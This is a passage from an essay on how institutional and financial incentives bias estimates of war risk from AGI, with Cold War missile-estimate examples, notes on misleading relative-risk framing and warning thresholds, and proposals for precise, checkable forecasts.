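The US Air Force, which would operate most of the new land-based missiles, gave some of the highest estimates of the Soviet missile force, while the Army and Navy gave much lower ones. The services had access to much the same evidence, but it was so limited that each could interpret it in a way that suited its budget.

AI companies have a similar interest. Mueller writes that firms and individuals have strong incentives to raise expectations of AGI because this attracts investment, and that the US government has a relatively small voice. Clark himself co-founded Anthropic, which sells advanced AI. One group can use a high estimate of the risk of war to demand more money for the race, while another can use it to demand a pause. A low estimate suits anyone who wants the race to continue without new rules.

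Knowing who paid for an estimate does not show whether it is wrong. The RAND programme that co-commissioned the essays by Fearon and Mueller takes gifts from Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn and other donors, several of whom also fund work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings. Such donors also have no obvious reason to want Fearon's conclusion that AGI will not overturn nuclear deterrence.

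An advocate can mislead with accurate numbers. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* includes giving relative risks in place of absolute ones. This practice is especially misleading when an advocate gives the benefits of a policy in one format and the harms in the other. A campaigner might say that delaying AI would "halve the risk of war" and raise the risk of falling behind a rival "by only three percentage points". If the risk of falling behind was 3% to begin with, the delay would double it to 6%.

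Analysts also have to think about their own careers. Suppose an agency expects 20 times as much blame for failing to warn of a war as for a false alarm. It will minimise its expected blame by warning whenever the chance of war is above 1 in 21, or about 4.8%, so the worked estimate of 5.2% would be just high enough for a warning. Warning at this level may be sensible, but about nineteen in twenty such warnings would be followed by peace. Leaders who thought a warning meant war was likely would soon start ignoring the warnings.

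Experts who are vague about a probability for fear of looking alarmist can end up looking alarmist anyway. *Communicating Uncertainty* points out that if health officials seemed to imply a 70% chance of a bird flu pandemic, they may have looked alarmist when none came, even if they meant 10%. It adds that experts may expect decision-makers to reward "bravado or waffling over candor".

Agencies can limit these biases by requiring every estimate to state the baseline, the change and the period, so that nobody can report only the figure that suits them. *Communicating Uncertainty* also cites a National Research Council recommendation that intelligence analysts routinely give probabilities precise enough for others to check against events. Checking forecasts of border clashes and missile tests could show within a few years whether an agency tends to exaggerate.
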